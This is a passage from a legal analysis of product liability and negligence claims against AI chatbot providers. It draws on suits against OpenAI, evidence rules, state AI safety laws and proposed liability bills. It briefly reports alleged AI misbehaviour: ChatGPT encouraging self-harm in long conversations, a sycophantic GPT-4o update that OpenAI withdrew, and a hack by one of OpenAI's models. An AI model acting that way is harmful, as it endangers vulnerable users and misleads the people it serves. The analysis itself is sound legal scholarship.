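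The Raines describe the old guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The passage they quote is narrower, since someone who admits to suicidal thoughts is not asking for content that promotes suicide. The February version still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. To show that the changes made ChatGPT more dangerous, the Raines would need evidence of how the model behaved under each set of instructions.

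The Raines also point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and allege that OpenAI chose not to use the same technology to stop conversations about suicide. This is good evidence that OpenAI could make its model refuse a request, but weaker evidence that it could have recognized the danger Adam was in, because a request for the text of a named book is much easier to identify than a teenager's decline over several months. By the Raines' own account, OpenAI's moderation software gave a photograph Adam uploaded on his last night a self-harm risk score of 0%. That score may be evidence of a faulty detector rather than a decision not to use a working one.

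OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blames his misuse of the app. These arguments mainly concern causation. If a jury accepted them, the Raines could lose even if all their allegations about the launch were true.

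### Where the cases stand

California lets one judge manage similar suits from different counties. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, as JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) also put challenges to the complaints on hold until the cases had a trial judge.

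That judge is Ethan Schulman. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December 1. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims could fail, leaving only negligence and a few other claims.

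In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding his paranoia. Hers sued in state court and his in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the state case was no reason to pause or dismiss the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether the model was defective or OpenAI was careless, but he noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about. Knowing that the model might encourage a user's suicide is different from knowing that it might encourage him to kill someone else.

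Other suits concern shootings. In September 2026, people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI in federal court, after the families of seven other victims sued in April. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

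The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that harmful products were safe. The states could therefore use the same internal documents as the families, but to compare what OpenAI knew with what it told the public.

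As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was careless, or to have set a trial date.

### What staff wrote and said

Internal messages can be the most direct evidence of what a company knew. Suppose an engineer at Alder wrote to her manager in December that the model stopped referring people to help after about four hours. If Alder released the model unchanged in January, Neil could prove that Alder knew of the danger that later hurt him. The manager's reply might show whether Alder went ahead because the only known fix made the model worse for everyone else, or because nobody wanted to move the launch date. But a single message can mislead, because in a large company someone will have worried about almost every possible problem.

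Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to Fortune (2025). Such warnings, if the plaintiffs find them, will be much better evidence than the public objections in the Raines' complaint. One OpenAI employee recalled that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on catastrophic risks from AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both remarks suggest that OpenAI was in a hurry, but neither mentions suicide or long conversations.

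A jury may never hear some of these remarks. Judges normally exclude a press quotation from an unnamed employee as hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that one side offers to prove that its content is true. The Raines would have to find the employee and take sworn testimony. An internal warning is easier to use because it can show that managers were warned, whether or not the warning was correct.

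In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's software flagged the alleged shooter's account for gun violence. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI closed the account without alerting the police, for which Altman has apologized. The company denies that public relations played any part, or that the head of that team was involved.

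Emails and meeting notes could show who made the decision and why. If the investigators made that recommendation, OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody had noticed the danger, but it could still argue that the decision was reasonable, given users' privacy and the difficulty of telling a plan from a fantasy.

### What the tests covered

A company's test reports show which dangers it looked for, how hard it looked and what it found. They help a plaintiff most when the tests concerned the danger that caused the injury. The Raines cite an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team that the testing of GPT-4o was "squeezed", but they also say that this team evaluates catastrophic risks. More time for its work might not have helped Adam unless OpenAI had spent some of it testing long conversations about suicide.

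Plaintiffs may also find useful results in a system card, where a provider publishes a model's test results and known limitations. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 includes results for GPT-4o. In the category of self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Edelson PC infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions.

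The card alone does not prove this, because OpenAI may have run other tests it did not publish. A 2025 result also does not show what OpenAI knew in May 2024. But the card helps with a problem Neil faced over Alder's four weeks of testing, which is how to show what an omitted test would have found. If GPT-4o failed more than a quarter of a multi-turn test in 2025, a similar test before launch would probably have revealed the weakness. OpenAI could answer that it had updated the model many times in between, or that the later test used harder prompts.

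Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to play down a problem, so a favorable report from one is strong evidence of care. Its weight depends on whether the evaluator had enough time, tested the version the company later released, and looked for the relevant danger. A clean report from an evaluator who spent two days testing only for help with weapons would be almost no evidence of care in Neil's case. If an evaluator warned Alder about long conversations before the release, the report would prove that Alder knew about the danger.

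Jurors may wonder why a company hired no outside evaluator if its own policy called for one, although going without one is not automatically careless. The Raines allege that OpenAI's policy required outside auditors for high-risk systems. They would have to show that GPT-4o was high-risk, and OpenAI had rated its overall risk as medium.

### What the company learned after release

Conversation logs show what the company could have noticed while people were using the model. According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems recorded that by March 2025 Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and that 67% of his conversations touched on mental health. These records do not prove that anyone at OpenAI saw the figures, but the Raines can argue that a careful company would have set up its software to alert someone. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger claim about actual knowledge,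 because they allege that people read the flagged conversations.

Other users' logs can show whether a failure was common enough that the company should have found it. In a copyright suit brought by newspapers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. In December 2025 she refused to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). If one conversation in 100,000 contained a reply like the one Neil received, a sample of 20 million would include about 200.

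A company that discloses a problem must have known about it by the date of the disclosure. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that broke its rules. The Raines treat this as proof that OpenAI had known of the flaw and hidden it. But OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time", which could include the four months after Adam's death. Drafts of the post and the research behind it might show when OpenAI found out.

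The date is less of an obstacle in the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) sued on his family's behalf that October. OpenAI had acknowledged the weakness eight months before he died, so if the weakness contributed to his death, the dispute would be over what the company had done about it since.

### When can a jury hear about a later fix?

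Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally excludes later fixes as proof of fault or a defect, but California's version does not cover strict liability. The California Supreme Court decided this in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), in which the plaintiff blamed a crash on the aluminum gear box of the vehicle he was riding in. International Harvester later switched to malleable iron, and the court held that the jury could hear about the change. It reasoned that a mass producer would not delay an improvement just to keep it out of one trial, because selling the unimproved product would lead to more injuries and lawsuits.

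This reasoning applies even more strongly to a closed release. OpenAI can deliver a fix to every ChatGPT user at once, so it would take an enormous risk by delaying the fix for the sake of one lawsuit.

*Ault* does not help plaintiffs in federal court, because federal courts in California follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986) and apply Rule 407 even to strict liability claims under state law. This could affect the two cases over the Connecticut killings. If OpenAI fixed a fault that autumn, the mother's estate could use the fix in state court to prove a design defect, but the son's estate could not do so in federal court. If Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a service, the state plaintiffs will lose their strict liability claims and the benefit of *Ault*.

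The order of events is harder to sort out when a model changes often. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after releasing it because the model had become what OpenAI called "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had sensed something slightly wrong before the release, but it went ahead because its other tests and a user trial had gone well, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

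Adam died before this update came out, so it cannot have caused his death. OpenAI withdrew it by returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, whose design his parents also object to. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of a safer alternative in *Raine*, even if the jury may hear about it under *Ault*.

Soelberg and his mother died more than three months after the withdrawal, so neither Rule 407 nor California's version would keep evidence of it out of their cases. Their estates could use that evidence to show that OpenAI knew by the end of April that its tests could miss sycophancy, and that the company could withdraw a version within days. In the coordinated cases, people were hurt on many different dates, so the rules may restrict evidence of an update in the case of someone hurt before it, but still let a plaintiff who was hurt later use the same update to show that OpenAI already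 knew of the problem.

Plaintiffs will not always want to use a later fix as evidence. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. To use the controls as proof of a safer design, the Raines would have to argue that they would have protected Adam, but in their complaint they call the controls superficial and note that a reporter got around them in minutes.

Many courts treat a company's tests or investigations after an injury differently from its fixes. Rule 407 restricts evidence of the fix, but the test results may still be admissible. The Raines might therefore use the GPT-5 system card even if they were in federal court.

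### Does liability discourage companies from looking for dangers?

If plaintiffs can use a company's test results against it but not its fixes, the company may prefer not to test. Suppose a company, Alder, suspects that its model has a fault that would cause $400 million of harm. If Alder does not investigate, plaintiffs have a 30% chance of proving it careless, so its expected liability is $120 million. If it confirms the fault and releases the model anyway, its own report raises that chance to 80% and its expected liability to $320 million. Fixing the fault would cost $200 million, half the harm it would prevent. But Alder expects to pay less if it never investigates, because confirming the fault would cost it at least $200 million, whether it fixed the model or released it anyway.

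The best answer to this problem is to treat a failure to investigate as careless in itself, since negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. If skipping an obvious test gave plaintiffs a 60% chance of winning, Alder's expected liability without an investigation would be $240 million, and it would do better to find and fix the fault. But plaintiffs have to show that the test was obvious, which is difficult if nobody at Alder wrote anything down. Published research by outsiders helps them show this. After several groups had reported that safeguards weaken in long conversations, a provider could not easily claim it had no reason to test for this.

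Strict liability also reduces how much a maker benefits from not knowing about a product's dangers. In California, a design can be defective even if its maker did not know of the danger, and the duty to warn covers risks the maker could have discovered with the best knowledge available. But a damaging report could still expose Alder to punitive damages, so it would keep some incentive not to look.

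Companies also need records to defend themselves. OpenAI won *Walters* partly because of expert evidence about its efforts to reduce false output. A provider that must prove its design's benefits outweigh its risks would struggle to do so without test results. Companies therefore have more reason to run tests they expect to pass than tests they expect to fail.

A company might also investigate but keep the results from plaintiffs by having its lawyers direct the work, since the law protects confidential legal advice and material prepared for a lawsuit. Sending a lawyer a copy of a routine safety test does not make it legal advice, and the protection does not cover the underlying facts. Still, a plaintiff may spend months fighting over the documents. Secrecy also makes the model less safe if warnings reach only the lawyers and not the engineers who could act on them.

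Some courts have recognized a privilege for companies' candid self-criticism, but most have refused. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit declined to protect routine safety reviews on a ship, reasoning that companies already have strong incentives to conduct them, including avoiding injuries and lawsuits. A broad privilege might encourage Alder to look harder for faults, but it would deprive Neil of the best evidence that Alder had found one and done nothing.

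The same problem affects companies' public disclosures. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states, in their October suits, cite OpenAI's own admissions about the July 2026 hack by one of its models. A company may disclose less after its earlier disclosure is cited in a complaint against it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the cases show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Some states already require large developers to report serious safety incidents, so those developers have less freedom to withhold what they find.

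## Do safety laws and industry standards settle what is reasonable?

The state laws that require incident reports also require large developers to follow a written safety plan, and a California law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for users who talk about suicide. Neil would want a breach of any of these laws to count as proof that Alder was careless, while Alder would want compliance with all of them to count as proof of care and end the case. Courts are usually more willing to accept the first argument than the second.

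### Breaking a safety law and obeying one

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court uses a safety statute in place of the general standard of reasonable care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without the lights that New York law required. Judge Cardozo wrote for the state's highest court that leaving the lights off without an excuse was "negligence in itself", so jurors could not decide that driving without them was careful enough.

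The doctrine applies only if the statute aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the plaintiff. The breach must also have caused the harm. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an 1874 English case, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. Their owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading, not to keep animals aboard.

States differ in how much weight they give a breach of a safety law. In California, a breach creates a presumption of carelessness, which a defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. In Illinois, a jury may find negligence from the breach but can still decide that the defendant acted reasonably. Section 4 of the Third Restatement similarly treats a product that violates a safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risks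 that law addresses.

Obeying a statute is usually only evidence of care, because legislators tend to set minimum requirements and may not have known about the danger that hurt the plaintiff. Compliance is more persuasive when the rule is recent and deals with that exact danger. Many states go further and have created defenses for companies whose products met federal regulators' standards, according to Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such a defense would help Alder only if a federal safety standard covered its model.

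### The companion chatbot law

The most useful statute for Neil is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol.

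Neil seems to have the better argument if Alder answers that it offers a general assistant, not a companion. The definition of a companion covers any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, and Neil confided in Alder's model for three weeks. The exemption for business and productivity tools applies only to bots with no other use.

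It is harder to say whether Alder broke the law. The model gave Neil a crisis line number several times, and Alder would argue that the law required it to maintain a protocol, not guarantee every reply. Neil would answer that a protocol that fails in long conversations does not prevent much, especially if Alder knew about the weakness. The details Alder published could help him if they describe a check on every message and Alder's logs show that the check stopped working that night.

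Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Neil's actual damages would probably be much larger. SB 243 also preserves other claims, so a working protocol would not by itself defeat them, and Neil could cite a breach of the statute as negligence per se. The statute fits his case well because it aims to protect users from self-harm.

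Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, but this duty doesn't cover Neil, who is 26. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A plaintiff should use that figure cautiously, since a high number could mean that the operator detects distress well or that many of its users are in distress.

### Can Alder blame the model?

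Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The section creates no new right to sue, so Neil would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

Alder keeps its other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Legislature (2025) noted that senators amended the bill that September to clarify this. Alder therefore could not escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the danger. Both arguments may rest on the same evidence of unpredictable behavior, so a judge might have to tell jurors how they may use that evidence.

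### Three laws about catastrophes

The other main state laws deal with much larger harms. They are *California SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

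A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Even if Alder broke its framework, Neil would have the same problem as the owner of the sheep, because the legislators were trying to prevent a different kind of harm. If Alder's model attacked a hospital network and 60 patients died, their families would have a much better argument.

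| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Private suits under the law | No provision for them; only the attorney general can seek penalties | Expressly none | Expressly none |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
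| What a plaintiff could use | The framework and summaries of risk tests | A framework that must describe "in detail" how the developer handles risks | An auditor's published list of material deviations |
| What a provider could use | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | An express right to argue that someone else was responsible | An audit that finds substantial compliance |

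All three laws preserve other legal remedies, so the patients' families could sue for negligence and cite the broken framework, although they could not sue under the statute itself. Whether the breach would count as negligence per se is less certain. Federal judges have disagreed about a similar point in data-breach suits, where plaintiffs cite a federal consumer protection law that private parties cannot enforce. A judge who rejected negligence per se could still let jurors consider the breach as ordinary evidence of negligence.

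Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on its findings. The developer can redact the published report but must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The state's copy is exempt from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still demand the report from the company in discovery.

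A clean audit is good evidence that a company followed its own plan, but much weaker evidence that the plan was adequate.

### How a company's promises can be used against it

A company's own rules do not normally set the legal standard. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell on another operagoer, who sued the opera house and cited its internal rules for ushers. New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself. If the rule demands more than reasonable care, breaking it is not even evidence of negligence. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by writing less demanding rules.

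The three laws on catastrophic risk change this for the frameworks they cover, because a developer that breaks its framework also breaks the law. Suppose Alder's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, and Alder skips the tests to avoid a delay that would cost $50 million. A $1 million penalty would not deter Alder, but the possibility that a jury would hear about the broken promise after a catastrophe might.

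But the laws specify what a framework must discuss, not how safe a model must be. Alder could replace the four weeks with "appropriate testing", a commitment that is much harder to break. New York's requirement to describe risk management in detail should make vague wording harder to defend. Companies also have other reasons to be specific, such as persuading customers and regulators that they are careful.

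Promises unrelated to these frameworks may help Neil more. If Alder's website promised to connect users in crisis with a trained person, he could use the promise as evidence that Alder thought doing so was feasible and worthwhile. He could also sue for misrepresentation if he had relied on the promise, for example by choosing Alder's app over a crisis line. Few users read such pages, so reliance may be hard to prove. State attorneys general can often challenge a misleading promise without proving reliance.

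Alder could also use its framework in its own defense. If a company wrote a detailed plan before the launch, followed it, and let outsiders check it, the plan is good evidence of a careful process. But it cannot settle the case, because the defendant wrote it.

### NIST guidance and industry codes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a risk management framework for AI in 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary, so ignoring them is not negligence per se. They recommend steps such as testing a system under conditions similar to its actual use and monitoring it after release. But they do not set an acceptable rate of harmful replies or specify when a conversation should end.

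That makes the guidance more useful to Neil than to Alder. If Alder never tested long conversations, an expert could explain that it skipped a step a federal agency had recommended. If Alder followed the guidance, it would still have to show that it responded sensibly to what it found.

Texas gives NIST's work more weight. Under its 2025 AI law, a company has a defense if it substantially follows the generative AI document and discovers its own violation through an internal review. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defense does not apply to private tort suits.

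Industry codes are evidence of custom, which a jury can reject. Their weight should depend on how specific they are, who wrote them and whether companies follow them. A code that commits companies to a measured failure rate in long conversations would be more persuasive than one that commits them to "responsible deployment". A voluntary standard can also become binding through SB 53, which requires a framework describing how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices. A developer that promises in its framework to follow a particular standard must then do so.

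### Bills that would define a defective model

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Its test for a defective design closely follows the Third Restatement's, so the plaintiff would have to prove a reasonable alternative design unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill also adopts the Restatement's rule on violations of safety laws and treats compliance with those laws only as evidence.

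In other ways the bill is broader than existing law. Its definition of design includes training, testing and unexpected behaviors, so jurors would not have to separate a poorly tested model from a poorly designed one, which Ramakrishnan fears they might otherwise have to do. The bill also covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, so the customer whom a sales agent defrauded could sue.

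A company's promises would also matter more under the bill. If a developer made a specific promise about its model and the model did not meet it, a person harmed as a result could recover damages without proving that the developer was careless. The bill does not list reliance on the promise among the things a plaintiff must prove.

The bill leaves unclear whether a plaintiff must propose a safer design to bring a strict liability claim. It attaches that requirement to claims that a developer failed to take reasonable care, but lists strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous product as a separate claim, without the requirement. Neil's lawyers would say that they could bring the strict claim without proposing a design, and Alder's would reply that this makes the requirement pointless.

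A related proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, was introduced in February 2026 and covers defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills in 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. Under one of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, following regulations or industry standards would not by itself defeat liability. The act would also declare advanced general-purpose models to be products even when companies deliver them as a service, which would remove the objection that could defeat Neil's strict liability claim. Each state would keep its own test for defects, but courts would also have to consider the provider's testing, its safety protocols and whether people had a practical way to stop the model.

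The bill would require providers to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a provider that failed to produce them. This would partly solve the problem of retired models, although the bill would not require providers to keep a working copy of the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, whatever standards they had met. The bill counts harm over twelve months as well as in single events, so 100 deaths or 500 serious physical injuries caused by one developer's models in a year would qualify as a catastrophe, even if each person was hurt in a separate conversation. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably reach that threshold through cases like Neil's, and the main dispute would then be how many of those injuries its models had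 caused.

In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Criminal liability would go well beyond the damages and civil penalties in the Future of Life Institute's bills.

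### Should meeting a standard protect a provider?

Some proposals would instead protect providers that meet a standard. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol, could be liable for a catastrophe only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, not through carelessness alone. The protocol would need only a high-level summary of tests, thresholds and safeguards. A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to federal testing.

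The shield would cover only the largest harms, so Neil could still sue. Suppose a careless release helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 99 people and injured nobody else. Their families could sue, but if the weapon had killed 100 people, no family could. Under the Future of Life Institute's second bill, the hundredth death would instead make the developer strictly liable.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, according to the headline of PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* record shows that the state senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026. About six weeks later, the governor signed SB 315, which contains no liability shield.

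Ball would ask more of providers. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, and a provider could choose one and submit to yearly audits. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models could not sue it in tort. The provider would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a lax body's license, every provider that body had certified would lose protection, so providers would have a reason to avoid lax bodies. Neil's claim would probably fall outside the scheme, because he blames the model's reply and not someone's misuse of the model.

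Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, because people can misuse such a basic technology in countless ways. He thinks foreseeability would not limit liability for a system as intelligent as a human, since almost any misuse of intelligence is foreseeable. He also objects that juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived, and that plaintiffs would sue the richest company instead of the most blameworthy. In the 1980s, vaccine and aircraft makers struggled to get insurance because of uncertainty about liability.

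These are good reasons for clear standards but weaker ones for immunity. Unlike a phone company, which carries whatever its callers say, a provider trains its model to answer some requests and refuse others. Yearly audits may miss faults in models that change every month. Immunity also leaves victims to bear their losses. Ball points out that victims receive about half of the money paid in tort litigation, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. But that program compensates people for their injuries, and the core elements of Ball's scheme include no compensation.

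Ball also suggests a milder version, in which certification would create a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff could rebut. Suppose a safeguard that the certified standard does not require would cost $10 million and prevent $40 million of harm. With full immunity, a provider saves money by leaving it out. With a presumption, adding the safeguard is cheaper if plaintiffs have more than a 25% chance of rebutting it, because

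25% × $40 million = $10 million.

The presumption is therefore the better option. It gives careful providers some predictability without making the certified standard the most the law can require. It would work only if plaintiffs could get the evidence they need to rebut it.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state law, including the tort rules that Neil relies on. The AI LEAD Act would do so only where state law conflicts with it, and would let states keep stronger protections. Others in Washington have sought to override much more state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that cannot itself repeal state AI laws, but directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and called for a federal law to override many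 of them.

In *Statement to the U.S. Senate*, Arnold (2023) urged Congress to preserve claims under state law by including a savings clause in any federal AI legislation. Arnold argued that state suits compensate victims and can adapt as new harms appear.

Federal law may block a state-law suit even when the federal statute has a savings clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag, although the federal car safety statute preserved claims under state law. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and the suit would have interfered with that choice. If a federal agency let providers choose between ending a dangerous conversation and continuing it with crisis information, Alder could make the same argument against Neil's proposed cutoff.

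An override's effect on his claims would therefore depend on its wording. If it displaced only state laws written specifically for AI, he would lose his claim under SB 243 but could probably still sue for negligence, because the duty to take reasonable care applies to everyone.

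## What if the user ignored a warning, misused the model or committed a crime with it?

If Neil proves that Alder released an unsafe model, Alder will point out that Neil accepted terms stating that the model was no substitute for professional care, and that he kept typing after it had given him a crisis line number several times. In suits over shootings, OpenAI similarly argues that it is not responsible for what ChatGPT's users did. Under the commentary to the Third Restatement, misuse can affect whether a product is defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how much the seller has to pay.

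### Which misuse should a provider plan for?

A manufacturer has to design for the ways people actually use its product, including some careless ones. In the Restatement's example of the limit, a chair maker does not have to design for a student who climbs the bars on the back of the chair to reach a high shelf and falls. California is stricter with makers, because under its standard jury instruction misuse excuses the maker only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

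Very little that people do with a chat model is extraordinary in this sense. Providers know that lonely people confide in models, that teenagers lie about their age, and that some users ask for help with violence. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for the woman whose stalker used ChatGPT to write reports about her, alleges that OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A company will struggle to argue that a danger was unforeseeable if it had already built software to detect that danger.

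A provider has to guard against a foreseeable misuse only if some precaution would reduce it without imposing an unacceptable burden. A knife maker, for example, can foresee stabbings but can't make a knife that cuts only food. If foreseeability were the whole test, a provider would be responsible for almost everything, as Ball fears.

The harm must also be of a kind the provider could have expected. Alder could foresee that its model might encourage someone in distress, and it did not need to foresee Neil himself or the exact words of the reply. But it could not have expected a user who showed no sign of illness to take advice on a chess move as a secret order to attack a neighbor.

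### What a warning can do

The Restatement has no fixed test for an adequate warning. Courts consider how clearly and forcefully it describes the danger, and who is likely to read it. Alder's terms are weak on all of these points. Neil saw them once, weeks before the injury, and they did not mention that the model might encourage self-harm late in a long conversation. He received the crisis line number at a better moment, but without any warning about the risk of continuing to talk to the model.

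Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependency. According to McGuireWoods, they claim that an adequate warning would have made him more skeptical, prompted him to seek help from people and prevented his death. The last claim is the hardest to prove. Many states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, but the defendant can rebut that presumption, and Alder would point to the crisis messages that Neil ignored.

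That evidence could hurt Alder on the design claim. Comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement says that a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a company can reasonably remove a danger, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. In the Restatement's example, a worker loses his balance on the back of a garbage truck and the compactor severs his foot. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but he couldn't obey it while falling, so he may still argue that the truck needed a guard.

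The Texas Supreme Court followed comment l in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a warning label showing an exploding tire throwing a worker into the air. The tire exploded and injured him. The court upheld the finding of a design defect because a tire with a stronger inner edge was feasible, and competitors already sold one. Neil has a better excuse than the mechanic, since a person in crisis is less able to act on a warning. If a filter would have stopped the harmful reply at an acceptable cost, Alder could not leave it out and rely on the crisis line number.

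Warnings are much more useful when no known design removes the danger and the user can easily avoid it. A lawyer who knows that models invent court decisions can look each one up before filing. OpenAI's warnings about errors helped it in *Walters* for a similar reason.

### What terms of use can achieve

Terms of use are a contract, so they bind a user only if the user had reasonable notice of them and agreed to them. Even then, under section 18 of the Third Restatement, sellers of new products cannot use disclaimers or waivers to defeat product liability claims for injuries to people. A waiver is more likely to hold up against a negligence claim or a claim for purely financial loss. But in 2007 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence after a disabled girl drowned at a city's swimming camp.

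A provider's terms of use can also change who decides the case. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland paused *Battle v. Microsoft*, a defamation suit over the company's Bing chatbot, so that it could go to private arbitration. Keeping a case away from a jury may protect the provider more than a disclaimer would.

A provider's terms of use may support a claim against the user, but they cannot take away the rights of someone the user defames or injures, because that person never agreed to them. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for their output, and in *Walters* the company cited them to describe ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool", according to Knowing Machines (2024). The court let the case continue anyway. Terms may also fail to bind a minor, who can usually cancel a contract and in California may do so until a reasonable time after turning 18.

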